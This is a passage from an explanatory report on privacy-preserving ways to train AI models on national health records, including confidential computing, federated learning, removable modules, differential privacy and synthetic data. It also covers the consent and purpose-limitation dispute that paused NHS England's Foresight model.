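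A trillion-weight model would not fit on that machine. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill eleven of its GPUs, and training needs several times more memory. The job would have to run across many machines, and the protection blocks the direct path GPUs normally use to exchange data between machines. The traffic must instead pass through the main processors at both ends, over an encrypted channel that ran at about 10 gigabytes a second in the tests. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow training. They expect a new hardware standard to restore the direct path eventually.

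NVIDIA says its newest platform, Vera Rubin, extends the protection across a rack of 72 GPUs, which would help with fine-tuning. But the company also sells networking equipment for clusters of a million GPUs, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*, and a cluster that size would have almost 14,000 of these racks.

The protection also has a known physical weakness. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone fits a small device between a server's memory and its processor. Current processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same value, so an attacker who records the traffic can match encrypted values to real ones and eventually recover secret keys. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker can also use the stolen keys to get around NVIDIA's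 GPU protection and run AI jobs unprotected. A health service could then see a valid signature and send its records to an unprotected machine.

Neither of the main processor makers plans to deal with this attack. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, but that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack. Guards would not have stopped the attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), which used only software to extract a root secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

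Even perfect hardware would protect patients only during training. Attestation proves which software ran, but someone still has to read that software and decide whether it is safe. A developer could write code that hides records in the least significant bits of the weights, and even code written in good faith could produce a model that has memorized a patient's record. If the agreement lets the developer take the weights, confidential computing does not show whether they are safe to release.

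### Sharing updates and keeping the records

In federated learning, a coordinator sends a copy of the model to each organisation that holds data, such as a hospital. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records for a while and returns the new weights. The coordinator averages them, usually giving larger hospitals more influence, and sends out the result for another round. Suppose three hospitals hold 18%, 54% and 28% of the patients, and after a round one weight is 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 in their copies. The new shared value is 0.018 + 0.108 + 0.112, or about 0.24.

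Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, tested this on 122,251 intensive care stays from the University of Chicago, Northwestern Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, in those proportions. They converted all the records to one format, with a shared vocabulary of 1,344 tokens. They then trained models with 77 million weights to predict twelve events after a patient's first day, including death, dangerously low blood pressure and the need for a ventilator. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the twelve events, after one pass through the training data.

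| Training data | Chicago | Northwestern | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own records | 0.770 | 0.794 | 0.798 |
| All three, by federated learning | 0.771 | 0.792 | 0.790 |
| All three, pooled in one place | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.808 |

Federated learning scored within 0.02 of pooling the records, but it did no better than a hospital training alone on all its own data. It helped most where data were scarce, and a hospital with fewer than about 3,000 training examples generally did better with a model from the other two hospitals. The averaging method mattered, since one more elaborate method scored at least 0.13 below pooling at every hospital. Few rounds of communication were needed, as the average AUC rose from 0.767 with one round to 0.779 with five and was 0.781 with both ten and fifty.

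These were real patients, but the team had gathered the records in one place to compare federated training with pooled training. The study therefore shows how well the method predicts, but doesn't test whether hospitals with separate computer systems, security teams and lawyers could run it. Nesta found that most British systems for analysing data across sites were still demonstrations. The exception was OpenSAFELY, which runs researchers' code inside the systems of two GP software companies and returns only aggregated results.

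Federated learning also leaks information, because each hospital's update depends on its patients' data, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of that data from the update. *HIPAA-Compliant AI Deployment Patterns in Clinical Settings* (2026) recommends secure aggregation, which hides each hospital's update from the coordinator. In a simple version, two hospitals agree on a random number. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so the number cancels out when the updates are added together. Hospitals can also add noise to their updates. Neither measure determines who is accountable for what the shared model later reveals.

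Federated learning suits England's medical letters and scans better than its GP and hospital codes. NHS England already holds the codes together nationally, so there is little reason to split them up for training. Letters and scans are scattered among hospitals, and federated learning would avoid another national collection. For a frontier model, the obstacle is equipment, because each hospital would need a GPU cluster and a full copy of the developer's weights. The data transfer is manageable, at about 40 terabytes to and from each hospital for ten rounds with a trillion-weight model.

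### A part of the model that comes off

FlexOlmo keeps what a model learns from one dataset in a separate part of the model. Shi and colleagues, many of them at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), based it on a mixture of experts, a common design in which each layer has several interchangeable modules and a router chooses among them.

A developer trains a model on public data and gives a copy to each data owner. The owner adds a second module to every layer, freezes the original model, and trains only the new module and its entry in the router. The owner then sends back the trained module. Nobody needs to see anyone else's data, and unlike hospitals in federated learning, the owners don't need to train at the same time.

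When the combined model processes a token, the router gives every module a score, selects the highest scorers and converts their scores into shares that add up to one. The layer's output is the sum

*y* = Σ *sᵢ Mᵢ(x)*

where *x* is the input, *Mᵢ(x)* is what module *i* produces from it, and *sᵢ* is that module's share. If a public module scores 2 and a health module scores 1, the formula used in FlexOlmo (the softmax) gives them shares of 73% and 27%. Deleting the health module removes its term from the sum, and the public module's share becomes 100%. The public module itself never trained on the records, so nothing from them remains.

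Shi and colleagues built a version with one public module and seven others, trained on news, code, mathematics, Reddit posts and other text that stood in for private data. Its average score over 31 tasks was 52.4, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller test with four modules, it scored 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computing and 51.5 with twice as much. Removing the news module made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on unrelated tasks.

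The team also tried to extract the mathematics documents, the most exposed set because the module had trained on it three times. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and sampled ten continuations per document. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The rate was 0.1% for the public model, which had never trained on this set, 1.6% for a model trained on mathematics alone, and 0.7% for the combined model. The combined model's rate, 70 documents in 10,000, may be acceptable for mathematics but not for hospital letters. Shi and colleagues recommend training with added noise if the data are private.

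The FlexOlmo study did not use patient records. The method may also work less well at the end of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) found that freezing the shared layers, as FlexOlmo does, made modules significantly worse at that stage. Its alternative lets some shared layers change while each module trains, then averages the resulting versions. Deleting a module afterwards would leave its influence in those averages, so the developer would have to repeat the merge without it.

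### A model that stays in the health service

A national-scale project in England has kept both the records and the model inside NHS England's secure environment. Ellershaw and colleagues set up the environment's first multi-GPU cluster, with support from the cloud companies AWS and Databricks, and used it to train Foresight, a health-record model with a vocabulary of 40,000 codes. Their proposed uses include forecasting demand for services and finding people at high risk. According to King's College London, the data and the model remain under NHS control, and the team earlier tried a version inside two NHS trusts.

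A health service that hosts a model can restrict who uses it, log their questions and shut it down. Patients still have to trust the service's staff and suppliers, and the model could reveal memorized details to a doctor who has no reason to know them. That risk is smaller than it would be with public access, because the users are identifiable and could lose their jobs for misusing the model.

Like Comet, Foresight is limited by its vocabulary of codes, so it can't replace a general model that can read a letter or explain its reasoning. A health service could instead fine-tune and host an open model, which would require lasting computing capacity next to the data. Nesta calls for accreditation standards that require enough computing power alongside the records, and one of its illustrative projects is a publicly controlled AI model trained on linked pathology images.

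### Releasing the data instead

Unlike these arrangements, an American proposal would move the records. It describes a public repository of de-identified and artificial health records that developers could use to train AI. The planning office of the US health department commissioned a study of the idea, NORC's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026), which recommends two tiers of access. Anyone could use low-risk data. For sensitive data, such as records of rare diseases or particular places, users would have to apply, pass a review and sign an agreement that limits the purpose, forbids redistribution and sets a date for deletion. The study represents its authors' views, not government policy.

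The repository would solve the computing problem, because developers could take the data to their own clusters. It would also let university groups without connections to a hospital check each other's work. Researchers with credentials can already get MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset used in several of the memorization studies, by signing an agreement.

NORC acknowledges that nobody would monitor who uses the open tier's data or why, that the controlled tier would rely on recipients to be trustworthy and report their own breaches, and that large clinical datasets would carry some risk of re-identification in either tier. It leaves the repository's owners to decide which users may download data and which must work in a secure environment. For more than a decade, UK Biobank vetted users, had them sign contracts and let them download data, and as a result files ended up on public websites.

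A companion report, *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026), would require contributing hospitals to supply a statistical assessment of re-identification risk and an account of how they told patients that AI developers might use their records. The repository's owners would audit its governance at least once a year. These requirements are useful for any arrangement, but an audit of access logs doesn't cover what happens after a download. A developer could train a model on the data and publish its weights without the repository's staff knowing.

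The Federation of American Scientists' *Establish Data-Sharing Standards for the Development of AI Models in Healthcare* similarly recommends that the US standards agency write common rules for anonymising, transferring and using health data, at an estimated cost of $5 million over about two years. These rules would help hospitals that now avoid sharing data because they are unsure of their liability, but hospitals would still lose control of any file they shared.

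### Three tests

Each arrangement can fail in a different way. The table covers an engineer at the cloud company who wants to see a neighbour's records, a developer that wants the trained weights, and a patient who withdraws after training ends.

| Arrangement | Curious engineer | Developer wants the weights | Patient withdraws | Real patient records so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model in the state's environment | Could read records in memory if the company's controls failed | The state can refuse | Retrain from the public version | 10,000 Yale records |
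| Confidential computing | Sees encrypted data, unless able to tamper with the hardware | The agreed software decides | Retrain | Published tests measured speed |
| Federated learning | Sees updates at the coordinator, or records at a hospital's own cloud supplier | Already has them, if it is the coordinator | Repeat every round | 122,251 hospital stays, gathered in one place |
| Removable module | Sees the module at the developer's site, or records at the state's | Receives the module | Retrain or delete the module | None in the FlexOlmo study |
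| In-house model | Same as for an open model | The state can refuse | Retrain and switch off the old version | 51 million patients |
| Released training data | Could read records at any recipient's site | Already has them | Ask every recipient to delete and retrain | MIMIC-IV |

An engineer who knows the dates of a neighbour's operation and hospital visit could find the neighbour's records even with names removed. Ordinary cloud hosting relies on access rules, logs and the threat of dismissal to prevent such a search. Confidential computing uses technical means to block engineers who work remotely, but an engineer who can physically open the server is a greater threat. The health service bears the risk of a physical attack on its records if the machines are in the developer's data centre, and the developer bears the risk to its model weights if they are in the health service's. With an independent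 host, neither side would have to trust the other's staff, but both would have to trust the host's.

A demand for the weights is harder to settle, because the same file would contain the developer's trade secrets and possibly patient details. A removable module limits the dispute to a smaller file but does not end it, because the module and the rest of the model exchange results at every layer for every token. In practice they have to run in the same place, so either the developer receives the module or the state receives the developer's model.

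If both sides agree that the finished model will never leave the protected hardware, confidential computing can prevent either from holding a readable copy. Approved users would receive only the model's answers. Speed should not be an obstacle. Asad and Grunseid found that protection slowed a finished model by only 1% to 3% on well-configured machines, though the slowdown could reach 30% to 40% with standard software. The arrangement would still depend on the hardware makers and on limits to what users can ask, and the developer could not use what the model had learned to improve its other products.

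When a patient withdraws, the health service can delete her record from the next training set, but the record has already influenced the existing weights. Removing that influence with certainty requires retraining without it. For a 7-billion-weight model and England's coded records, retraining might take three days on one machine, so a health service could retrain on a fixed schedule and leave out everyone who had withdrawn since the last run. With FlexOlmo's design, only the module trained on the dataset containing her record would need retraining, but the whole module would have to be retrained because a single person can't be removed from it. In federated learning, the hospitals average their copies of the model, which spreads her influence to every copy in the first round, so all of them would have to start again.

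After retraining a model without a withdrawn patient's records, the host must also delete the old version so that nobody can compare the two models' answers about that patient. A health service can do this if it holds the only copies. If it had released the data, it would have to rely on the recipients for deletion, and many of UK Biobank's recipients had not confirmed it.

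## Differential privacy and synthetic records

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit, during training, on how much any one record can change what the model reveals. The limit holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented, whereas a test on a finished model shows only what particular attacks reveal about particular patients. Differential privacy also reduces accuracy, often most for patients with rare conditions.

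### What the formula promises

Suppose a developer trained a model twice, once with Helen Marsh's record in the data and once without it. Training of this kind involves random choices, so each run could end in many different models. The standard definition, which Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025) give in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, a review of 74 studies, limits how far the two runs can differ:

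Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ

*M* is the training procedure, *D* and *D′* are datasets that differ by one record, *O* is any set of possible results, and *e* is about 2.718. Adding or removing Helen's record may change the probability of any set of results by at most a factor of *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance δ (delta). Developers usually keep delta below one divided by the number of records. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection.

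Epsilon also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Helen's record was in the data, or odds of 1 to 99. Ignoring delta, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most *e*^ε. With an epsilon of 2, the odds rise to at most 7.4 to 99, a probability of about 7%.

| Epsilon | Largest factor on the odds | Highest value a 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
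| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

Everyone is known to be in a national dataset, so an attacker would want to learn a person's diagnosis instead. Swapping a record that contains a stroke for one that doesn't can count as two changes, removing one record and adding another. With an epsilon of 2, the probability of a given output could then differ by a factor of up to 55 between the two versions of the dataset.

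The limit covers only what Helen's own record adds. If a model learns from other patients that strokes are common among women with her prescriptions, anyone can apply that to her. *Privacy at Scale in Networked Healthcare* (2026) expresses the protection in money. An insurer who knew about a trial patient's condition would raise her premium by $600, but if researchers analysed the trial with an epsilon of 1, the results could raise it by only about $5.

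### Training with clipped and noisy updates

Most developers achieve differential privacy by changing how a model learns from each batch of data:

1. The software draws a random batch of records.
2. For each record separately, it calculates an update, which is a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the model's error on that record.
3. It measures the overall size of each update and shrinks any that exceeds a fixed cap. With a cap of 1, it cuts an update of size 5 to a fifth and leaves one of size 0.5 alone.
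4. It adds the updates together, then adds random noise in proportion to the cap.
5. It adjusts the weights by the noisy result and starts again with a new batch.
6. A running tally adds up the privacy spent in every round and gives the final epsilon.

Clipping limits how much one patient's record can influence a training update, and the added noise hides whether the record had any influence. The amount of noise doesn't grow with the batch, so it distorts the update less when the batch is larger.

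Training several versions of a model and keeping the best also weakens the privacy guarantee, as *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) points out. A checker who receives one model with an epsilon of 2 would therefore need to know how many others the developers trained on the same records.

### The patient as the unit

Differential privacy protects one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion weights, then the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from start to finish. Its guarantee has an epsilon of at most 2 and covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy separately.

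A patient's history can be much longer than one sequence. If Helen's letters fill five sequences, the epsilon for all of them together is 10, and the maximum factor by which an attacker's odds can increase rises from about 7 to about 22,000. The real leak might be far smaller, but the guarantee would no longer rule out an attacker becoming nearly certain.

England's coded records average about 330 tokens a patient, so if the developer gave each patient a separate sequence, most people's codes would fit in one. The records that didn't fit would belong to patients with long illnesses, and adding letters would make many more records too long. To protect these patients as well as the others, the developer has to combine everything from each patient into a single update and clip that update.

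Knolle and colleagues trained models on medical data with an epsilon of 1 for each record. Some patients were still more exposed to membership inference than the guarantee for a single record allowed, because they had contributed several records.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) found that memorization can also harm a patient's care. The team trained 200 models for each dataset on patients' earlier records and tested them on the same patients' later ones. When a patient came back with a new condition, models that had trained on that patient's earlier records were more likely to miss it than models that had not. The number of extra missed diagnoses was modest, and the clinical use was simulated. The finding still matters for a national model, because almost everyone it served would have been in its training data.

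The team then retrained smaller models on heart tracings with differential privacy. When the guarantee covered only single tracings, at an epsilon of 1, a substantial share of later predictions still changed. Extending it to all of a patient's data left at most two later tracings affected in one dataset and none in a larger one, even at weak privacy settings. Patient-level protection also has gaps, because a person may appear in a database under two identifiers, or a daughter's record may mention her mother's stroke.

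Some medical developers still protect single training examples rather than all of a patient's records. *PrivMedChat* (2026) describes a model trained with differential privacy for conversations between doctors and patients. It protects single examples by default and uses patient-level accounting only when a deployment requires it.

Protecting whole patients is harder than protecting individual sequences, partly because there are fewer patients. VaultGemma's 13 trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences. It trained for 100,000 rounds on batches of about 518,000 sequences, so each sequence came up about four times. With batches of the same size drawn from England's 57 million people, each patient would come up about 900 times. Each appearance weakens the privacy guarantee, so a developer would have to train for fewer rounds, add more noise or accept a larger epsilon.

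### What a private model loses

VaultGemma's developers compared it with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 (1 billion weights) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
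| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The developers conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. When they prompted the model with passages from about a million training samples, they detected no memorization, whereas every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

In the June 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026), one of VaultGemma's developers, still used the model to show that differential privacy works at production scale, but concentrated on fine-tuning. That approach would suit health records, because a developer could train a general model on public text in the ordinary way and add noise only when training on patient records. Mohammadi and colleagues report that starting from a pretrained model is often necessary. In one comparison, private models trained from scratch on scans learned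 nothing useful, while pretrained ones kept most of their accuracy.

The guarantee would then cover only the records used in fine-tuning. If the public text included patient data, such as the UK Biobank files that researchers posted online, the model could still reveal it.

Private fine-tuning also makes it harder for a model to learn new facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with six billion weights on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics that were mostly new to it, then had it write articles on those topics. On average, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with an epsilon of 16 and 31.6% with an epsilon of 8. The model scored 32.9% before any fine-tuning, so the strictest setting produced no measurable gain. The model also made false statements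 instead of leaving out what it had not learned.

In a smaller experiment, the team trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. With an epsilon of 13 or less, it failed to learn even those that appeared 60 times a pass. Much larger batches would help, but rare facts would still be the hardest to learn.

### Rare diseases and small groups

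The cost for medical models varies widely with the kind of data. These are some of the results that Mohammadi and colleagues collected, with the epsilon in brackets:

| Data and measure | Ordinary training | Stronger protection | Weaker protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans, AUC | 0.997 | 0.920 (0.5) | 0.993 (8.0) |
| Chest X-rays, AUC | 0.897 | 0.840 (0.5) | 0.874 (7.9) |
| Speech disorders, accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (0.9) | 95.3% (7.5) |
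| Skin images, accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (3) | 61.2% (10) |

An average can hide a much larger loss for a small group. A batch of 518,000 people drawn at random from England would include about twelve with Takayasu arteritis and about 9,000 with a condition that a million people have. The noise is the same for both, so it obscures a pattern from twelve patients far more than one from 9,000. Clipping adds to the problem because a model makes larger errors on unusual patients, so their updates tend to be larger and the cap removes more of each one.

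*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives the same effect mathematically, with higher error rates for underrepresented groups. Developers can reduce this effect by setting a minimum for the cap when using methods that lower it automatically during training. In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025), this improved accuracy for the worst-served classes. But most of the medical studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed did not report results for separate groups of patients.

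Models trained with differential privacy are most likely to learn too little from people with rare conditions, who are the people for whom researchers want national coverage. This weakens one of the main arguments for using a whole population's records. Knolle and colleagues regard some trade-off between privacy and performance as inevitable, particularly for rare diseases.

### Why artificial records can still be private ones

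Synthetic records are artificial patient histories that resemble real ones. A developer trains a generator on real records, then uses it to produce as many synthetic ones as needed. *Generating Benchmark Health Data Using a Tabular Diffusion Transformer* (Yan, Pilgram and colleagues, 2026) lists uses such as simulating rare conditions and letting hospitals work together without sharing patients' data. A health service could also train a generator inside its secure environment and give an AI company only the synthetic records, which the company could then use for training on its own computers.

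Synthetic records can still identify real patients. A generator that had memorised Helen's history could produce a record of a woman born in 1958 in Shropshire, with a hip replacement on 6 May 2019 and a stroke on 2 November 2021. The record would have an invented key, but her colleague would still recognise her. An output checker could read the file and not notice, because every row is supposed to look like a patient's record.

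Developers of synthetic record generators test for membership inference inconsistently. Stibbe and colleagues compared four prominent generators that produce patient histories event by event. The developers of all four reported a membership inference test, but the tests differed. One team ignored the order of events in each history, and another labelled the half of the records closest to the synthetic ones as training data, so the scores can't be usefully compared. All four teams reported only averages.

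Stibbe and colleagues argue that developers should audit these generators as they would language models, with reconstruction and canary tests on individual patients. They concede that an audit cannot prove a dataset is legally anonymous, but say it would give data holders evidence about the most exposed patients. Their demonstration on the model overtrained on 1,000 patients does not show how often real generators memorize.

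Training the generator with differential privacy would protect every record it produced, however many there were, but would again reduce accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a health-record generator by Chin-Cheong and colleagues whose AUC was 0.800 without differential privacy, 0.661 with an epsilon of 1, and 0.678 with an epsilon of 10. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that when developers model each group separately under strong privacy, the smaller group does worse. A frontier model trained on the synthetic records could learn no more about Takayasu arteritis from them than the generator had retained.

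### A proof or a test

Supporters of a formal guarantee argue that nobody can check the intentions of everyone who will use a released model, and *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* concludes for this reason that diagnostic models need formal protection. Tests also miss people. Even a perfect test that found no leak among 228,508 patients could leave about 750 exposed across England, while a patient-level guarantee covers each of them. Moritz Knolle, the lead author of both memorization studies, told Physics World (2026) that hospitals have not widely adopted differential privacy. His team is optimistic that the accuracy loss can be kept small, and would accept strict access limits as an alternative.

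The argument for relying on tests is that the guarantee describes the worst possible leak, and the real one may be much smaller. An epsilon of 2 allows a membership test to reach an AUC of 0.88 against any patient. The coded-record model at Imperial, trained without differential privacy, averaged 0.549 in its canary test. Although this compares an average with a worst case, the gap suggests that a developer could lose a lot of accuracy to prevent a leak that was already small. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, propose judging the risk by how people would realistically use a model. Ramesh and colleagues urge caution about differential privacy in medicine because a model that invents facts can also hurt patients.

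The experiments on heart tracings give each side some support. Patient-level training at an epsilon of 1,000 almost eliminated the effect on later predictions, but a limit that loose provides no meaningful formal guarantee, so only a test could show that it worked. In one of the two datasets, the same setting still left signs of memorization on more than 74,000 of the tracings used in training, which a check of later predictions alone would have missed. A developer could therefore use a weak guarantee to reduce memorization, but would have to say that the reduction had been tested rather than proven.

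A strong patient-level guarantee would be most valuable when the health service cannot take the model back, because its weights are published or it runs on a company's servers. But VaultGemma has a thousandth as many weights as a trillion-weight model, and its guarantee covers only about 750 words at a time.

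## Consent, opt-out and use for a new purpose

A model can be trained on Helen Marsh's record without her agreement even if it reveals nothing about her. English law has several rules on when this is allowed, and a use of her record can satisfy one and break another. A dispute over these rules has halted the country's largest attempt so far at this kind of training, the Foresight model, which researchers trained inside NHS England's secure environment.

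### Consent, and what can replace it

A person gives explicit consent when she clearly states that she agrees to a particular use, after learning what it involves. With an opt-out, the data holder may use her record unless she objects. Patients in England have two opt-outs. With a Type 1 objection, a patient tells her GP practice not to share her confidential information except for her care. With the National Data Opt-out, she asks the whole health and care system to keep her confidential information out of research and planning. This second opt-out does not apply to anonymous data, data that the law requires an organisation to supply, or studies she has explicitly agreed to join.

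The government also has legal powers that don't require anyone's agreement. The health secretary can direct NHS England to collect certain data, and GP practices must then supply them.

Under the duty of confidentiality, which comes mainly from court judgments, a doctor may not pass on what a patient has confided unless the patient agrees, the law requires or permits it, or there is an overriding public interest. Data protection law adds a rule called purpose limitation, under which an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not then use it for an incompatible one. British law generally treats scientific research as compatible if researchers apply the required safeguards.

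Suppose a university wants the letters about Helen's stroke, with her name still on them. It might get them in three ways:

| Rule | The hospital sends them without asking anyone | The Health Research Authority approves the study first | A law orders hospitals to send them for pandemic research, and the university studies hip implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | No | No | No |
| National Data Opt-out | The hospital ignored it | Applies | Usually does not apply to data the law requires |
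| Duty of confidentiality | Broken | Met | Met for pandemic research only |
| Purpose limitation | Probably met, because the use is research | Probably met | Doubtful, because the law set a narrower purpose |

If the hospital asks nobody, it breaks Helen's confidence, even if the study is worthwhile and compatible with the original purpose. Under the pandemic order, the hospital did nothing wrong, but the university went beyond the purpose for which it received the letters. The argument about Foresight was also about whether data had been used beyond its permitted purpose.

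### Covid-19 data for a model of every disease

In April 2020 the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, and the Royal College of General Practitioners, the GPs' professional body, supported a national collection of GP data as a stopgap for the covid-19 emergency. The law obliged practices to supply the data, but only for covid-19 purposes. According to NHS England (2026), these include research on the disease and on how the pandemic affected people's access to care. NHS England agreed to leave out patients with a Type 1 objection, although the law did not oblige it to. The National Data Opt-out did not apply to the collection, and it generally does not apply to covid-19 uses of the data. NHS England also agreed to consult both organisations on every access request its application service receives.

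Foresight used these data under the same arrangement as the Takayasu researchers. A consortium had one agreement with the NHS, and its board approved individual projects. *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a health minister's written answer to Parliament, lists eight reviews of that agreement by independent advisers between June 2020 and November 2022. A group representing the GP profession also reviewed it in June 2020 and July 2021. The independent advisers did not review individual projects.

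The consortium approved Foresight in December 2023. The title of its entry in a public register, HDR UK's *Foresight*, refers to patients "across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the text describes plans for "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". The entry lists 29 datasets, including mental health services, talking therapies and maternity care as well as GP records and covid-19 tests.

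According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events from November 2018 to December 2023. The poster by Ellershaw and colleagues reports fewer patients and more events. Ball's *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (2025) reports that the team used Llama 2, a language model whose weights Meta had published. NHS England says that the cloud suppliers, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, could not see the records, the model or its results.

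The partners announced the project on 7 May 2025. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a research centre in London, said that predicting hospital admissions, heart attacks and new diagnoses could allow earlier treatment across England. The British Heart Foundation said researchers would use "anonymous patient data", although the records were only de-identified. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, was more careful, saying that it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could identify a person from rich health data (quoted in ZME Science).

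### The objection and the pause

A joint committee of the BMA and the RCGP said it had not known that anyone was using the covid-19 data to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to stop the work and refer itself to the ICO, the data protection regulator. The RCGP's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure "data isn't being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project on 29 May, and its data protection officer began a review.

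In its defence, NHS England told Digital Health (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025) that the GP profession's advisory group had reviewed the agreement, that only approved researchers had worked on the data, and that NHS staff check all results before release. These statements were accurate, but the group's last review was more than two years before Foresight started. Whether NHS England kept its commitment to consult depends on whether a "request for access" means the consortium's agreement or each project under it. A GP reading the commitment would probably have expected to hear about a project of this size.

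The campaign group medConfidential said that the consortium had approved its own projects. Merron (2025) contradicted part of this claim in *NHS*, a written answer, saying that no project could proceed without approval from both the board and the NHS's representative on it. The group is right that nobody independent of the consortium and the NHS examined Foresight before the training.

### The complaints and their outcome

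medConfidential set out its complaint in *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (July 2025). It argued that the records were still personal data, that a general model went beyond covid-19, and that the independent advisers should have seen the project. It accepted that NHS England could lawfully ignore the National Data Opt-out for pandemic work, but said that this exemption would not apply if Foresight was not a pandemic project. It also said that NHS England ended the consortium's approval route in June and sent its pending projects to the independent advisers, who at first did not support most of them.

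The ICO's conclusions are hard to establish. It released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to a September 2025 entry in its disclosure log (ICO, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). NHS England's advisers received an update in a confidential session in August, according to the minutes (NHS England, 2025).

The fullest account is *The Adolescent Health Study* by medConfidential, one of the complainants. It says that HDR UK, the institute that houses the consortium's data centre, told the ICO it made no decisions about access. The ICO then decided that HDR UK was not a controller, the legal term for an organisation that determines why and how personal data are used. It treated NHS England as the controller, so the complaint against HDR UK fell away. According to medConfidential, the ICO also found that the project had not followed NHS England's rules, but accepted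 it as covid-19 research because NHS England did. medConfidential adds that the investigation report does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot check either statement.

In August 2026 the researchers published a preprint, a paper released before peer review. In a passage that medConfidential quotes, they say that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, including one on the full dataset. They had also generated predictions of covid-19 outcomes and calculated summary scores, but had not yet asked to take the scores out of the environment. There are therefore no published results on how well Foresight works. medConfidential asks what the confident announcement of 2025 was based on. Much of it described what the model could do in future, and the researchers could see their scores inside the environment. But NHS England also claimed in its case study that Foresight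 "demonstrates significant potential benefits", which is too strong for results that no output checker had reviewed.

NHS England still lists the project as paused. According to medConfidential, the researchers have not submitted it for fresh approval, and HDR UK has asked to move the work to a smaller environment in Wales. The trained model was in a locked folder on NHS England's platform when the group complained.

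### For and against Foresight

The researchers' argument starts from the failures of prediction models during the pandemic. According to the register entry, most of these models answered one narrow question, such as a hospital patient's risk of dying from covid-19. They could not easily be adapted to new questions, and might mislead doctors about patients with rare diseases whom the developers had not included. A model trained on everybody could answer questions that nobody had anticipated, which would be useful in the next pandemic. NHS England adds that whole-population data cover minority groups and rare diseases that smaller datasets often miss. Asking for consent would weaken that coverage, because people who volunteer for research tend to be healthier and better off than those who do not. The researchers can also point out that the records and the model stayed under NHS control throughout.

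GPs handed over records for the COVID-19 emergency, and researchers used them for a model of all diseases. This is the critics' main objection, and strict control of the data does not answer it. The objection would stand even if the model had memorized no patient's record. NHS England's case study lists "expand use cases beyond COVID-19-related research" among the project's aims, an aim that the 2020 permission did not cover. Hawthorne warned that if patients lose trust in how the NHS uses their data, they will also lose the benefits of AI.

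The researchers' point about coverage is a good reason to use everyone's records, but it does not justify avoiding a review. Taking the plan to the GP profession's advisers in 2023 would not have removed any patients from the dataset. The advisers might have refused, but the government could then have openly sought a wider permission.

### Changing the purpose by law

The government has widened the use of pandemic data. OpenSAFELY, the platform that runs researchers' code inside GP systems, began with covid-19 research. The health secretary later issued directions for practices to take part in a service that covers other research, as Pulse's *GPs instructed to make anonymised patient data available for research* reported.

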